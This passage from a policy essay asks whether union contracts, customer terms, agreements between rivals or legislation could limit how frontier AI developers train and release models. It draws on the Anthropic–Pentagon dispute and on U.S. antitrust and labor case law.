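Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had disclosed. Most union contracts allow dismissal only for good cause and let an arbitrator decide whether the employer had it. Under such a contract, an arbitrator could have read the messages to METR, compared them with the policy and ordered OpenAI to rehire the researchers if it had dismissed them unfairly. Unlike the release of a model, job security is clearly a subject that American employers must discuss with a union. A rule against unfair dismissal may be the most useful protection that employees could realistically win, though it would limit a developer's models only indirectly.

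### Customers and the Pentagon dispute

A large customer can set conditions on what it buys. Netflix, for example, does not want AI tools to train on its production data. But customers mostly bargain to protect themselves, and a studio has little reason to care how a chatbot behaves in a hospital.

A union might try to use the studios' buying power by proposing that they buy AI only from developers that pass outside safety tests. This would be legally risky, because federal labor law generally forbids a union and an employer to agree that the employer will stop doing business with someone else. In *National Woodwork* (1967), the Supreme Court allowed a clause under which carpenters refused to install ready-made doors, because the clause preserved work they had traditionally done. A clause that protected writers' jobs might be allowed for the same reason, but one meant to protect the public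 probably would not.

In the best-known dispute of 2026, the developer wanted limits that its customer opposed. Anthropic's agreement with the US Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses," according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

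Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the company's model, Claude, was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated AI when they wrote existing surveillance law. He traded draft clauses with the department for three months and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

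Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

The courts have since divided. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but that the department could still choose a different supplier. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and on November 20 Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that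 the full court would probably grant it.

The dispute shows that a use limit can be hard to enforce even when it is easy to write. The California court described Anthropic's restrictions as "a purely contractual limit." The company could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. Anthropic might never learn about a secret surveillance program, whereas a writer can at least read the script that a studio gives her.

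Anthropic also lacked the leverage of a union that represents nearly everyone in a craft. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees urged both companies to resist the pressure, as Anthropic had. If all three had insisted on the same restrictions, the department would have had far fewer alternatives.

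In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes the serious argument that the armed forces cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. An elected government also has a better claim than a private company to decide how to defend the country. But these are reasons to end a contract, which Anthropic had offered to make easier, not to punish the company. The appeals court was more worried about the model itself. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block military work.

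### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Axios compared developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each side does best by acting selfishly but both would do better if they cooperated. Suppose two developers can each release a powerful model now or wait three months to test it. The table gives invented figures for what the first developer expects to gain, after allowing for losses from accidents.

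| First developer's choice | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Release | $12 billion | $7 billion |

Releasing pays more whatever the rival does. If both developers release for this reason, each gets $7 billion instead of the $10 billion it would get if both waited. A binding agreement could solve this problem by setting a penalty of more than $3 billion for releasing early, which would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did.

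Such an agreement would be risky under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay new products restricts what customers can buy. A good motive may not make the pact legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

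Developers could probably still adopt a common method of testing models, since courts often allow industry standards. A promise not to sell a model until rivals were ready would be much harder to defend.

The studios could agree on AI terms together because they were bargaining with unions. The leading case on this antitrust exemption, *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), arose when the National Football League's clubs deadlocked with the players' union over the pay of reserve players. The clubs jointly imposed a wage of $1,000 a week, and the players won an antitrust award of more than $30 million. The Supreme Court ruled for the clubs because their action had grown out of lawful bargaining, took place during and immediately after the negotiations, concerned a subject they were required to negotiate and affected only the parties to the bargaining.

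An agreement between several developers and a union to delay a model would have trouble with the last two points, because developers probably have no duty to bargain over releases and a delay would affect customers and competitors. Courts have long been suspicious of unions that help businesses control a market. In *Allen Bradley* (1945), the Supreme Court denied protection to a New York electricians' union that had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere.

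The exemption can cover a limit on sales if it is closely tied to working conditions. In *Jewel Tea* (1965), the Court protected an agreement that stopped Chicago food stores from selling fresh meat after 6 p.m., because the limit was closely related to the butchers' working hours. By analogy, developers and a union might be able to require that qualified staff supervise every large training run. That rule would concern the employees' own work, even if it also slowed the development of new models.

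Developers have legally safer ways to cooperate. Companies can generally lobby the government together without violating antitrust law, even for rules that would restrict competition. Congress could also exempt safety agreements or let a regulator approve them. The signers of the pacing letter could therefore lawfully ask the government to act, whereas a private agreement between their employers might have led to a lawsuit.

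### Limits on use and limits on training or release

Contracts work best when the people who negotiate a limit would be harmed by a breach and would probably notice it. For example, an actor whose voice appears in an advertisement without her consent is harmed and is likely to find out. The table applies these two conditions to several limits that someone might seek from a developer or its customers.

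| Limit | How a breach might come to light | Who would bear most of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No replica of a performer without consent | The performer sees or hears it | The performer |
| No punishment for refusing a project | The employee knows | The employee |
| No use in autonomous weapons | The customer's records, which the developer may not see | People in a war zone |
| No large training run without safety tests | The developer's computing records | The public |
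| No release before outside evaluators approve | Anyone can see a public release, but not use inside the company | The public |

A union can negotiate over harms to strangers, but its members have less to gain from doing so. Suppose a three-month delay would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm, spread evenly over 300 million people. The benefit is about $3.33 a person, or $4,000 in total for a union with 1,200 members. If the delay reduced the value of each member's company shares by $1,000, the members would lose $1.2 million in total. A union that considered only their financial interests would give up the delay in exchange for a small raise.

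Workers also act on principle. Liguori gave up her job over military contracts that did not affect her pay, and the DeepMind organizers are asking for a right to refuse work rather than a share of its profits. But unions can give up demands based on principle at the end of a long negotiation. In 2026 the Writers Guild put its health fund ahead of payment for AI training, even though that payment would have gone to its own members.

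The public also could not enforce the deal. If a developer broke a promise to test a model, the union could take the developer to arbitration or drop the case. A person harmed by the model would usually have no right to bring a claim under the union's contract. Even if the union won, money might be a poor remedy for a dangerous release. An arbitrator with wider powers than the actors' contract grants could order the developer to withdraw a model that ran on the developer's own servers.

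Nobody could withdraw an open-weight model after its release, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters, and copies would remain on thousands of computers whose owners had not signed any agreement. Developers also disagree about whether such releases need limits. Willison discusses the pacing letter alongside an earlier open letter that supported open weights and that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

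### Bargaining and legislation

The best argument for bargaining is that workers know where a rule will fail. The writers understood that an AI outline could count as assigned material and reduce their pay, a problem that few legislators would have noticed. Employees at a frontier developer would know which safety tests a team could rush or rig. Bargaining can also be fast. The WGA won its AI rules within five months of the start of its strike, while the full Senate has still not voted on the federal NO FAKES bill. And the parties can fix weak wording at the next renewal, as SAG-AFTRA did in 2026 with the definition of "scripted."

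Adam Seth Litwin, who studies labor relations at Cornell University, argued in *Hollywood's Deal With Screenwriters Just Rewrote the Rules Around A.I.* (2023) that the writers' contract set a precedent by showing that workers could have a say in how employers use AI. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution reached a similar view in *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024), though she cautioned that most workers exposed to the technology have no union.

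In *Data and Democracy at Work* (2023), published before the Hollywood settlements, Georgetown University law professor Brishen Rogers argued that American labor law leaves employers largely free to introduce new technology on their own terms. This is a reason to doubt that bargaining could limit frontier developers. Bargaining is especially hard to start in the software industry. Steinhorn cites federal figures showing that 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with about 10% of workers elsewhere.

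All three scholars were mainly concerned with companies that use AI on their own workers. The WGA had to persuade studios to pay writers properly when the studios used ChatGPT, but it did not have to persuade OpenAI to change the product. Litwin and Kinder's optimism therefore applies most directly to deployers, the organizations that use AI models in their own work or products. It extends to limits on training and release only to the extent that a developer's staff can make those limits part of their own working conditions.

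A law could reach much further than bargaining. Amodei (2026), who opposes a general pause, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier developers. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to models inside the company, which a limit on public release would miss.

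These rules would bind every frontier developer under American law, including those whose employees had no union. A cautious company would no longer have to fear falling behind its American rivals, though it might still fear falling behind foreign ones. But the rules are only proposals, from the head of a company they would regulate. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed them as "regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. His suspicion is reasonable, since established developers can afford compliance costs that might stop a start-up. Congress could reduce that risk by applying the rules only to the most powerful models.

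Governments and companies can also make voluntary agreements without a union or a legislature. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate." They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. A Hollywood contract covers far fewer subjects, but it lets an underpaid writer demand arbitration and recover a specific sum, while the Paris Call gives nobody a comparable claim.

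Legislators could also make bargaining more useful. Congress could require developers to negotiate with their employees over safety testing, and protect those who refuse dangerous work or talk to outside evaluators. Britain could extend a recognized union's bargaining rights beyond pay, hours and holidays. Employees would then have a legal right to discuss the decisions that DeepMind's organizers care about, although the company could still say no.
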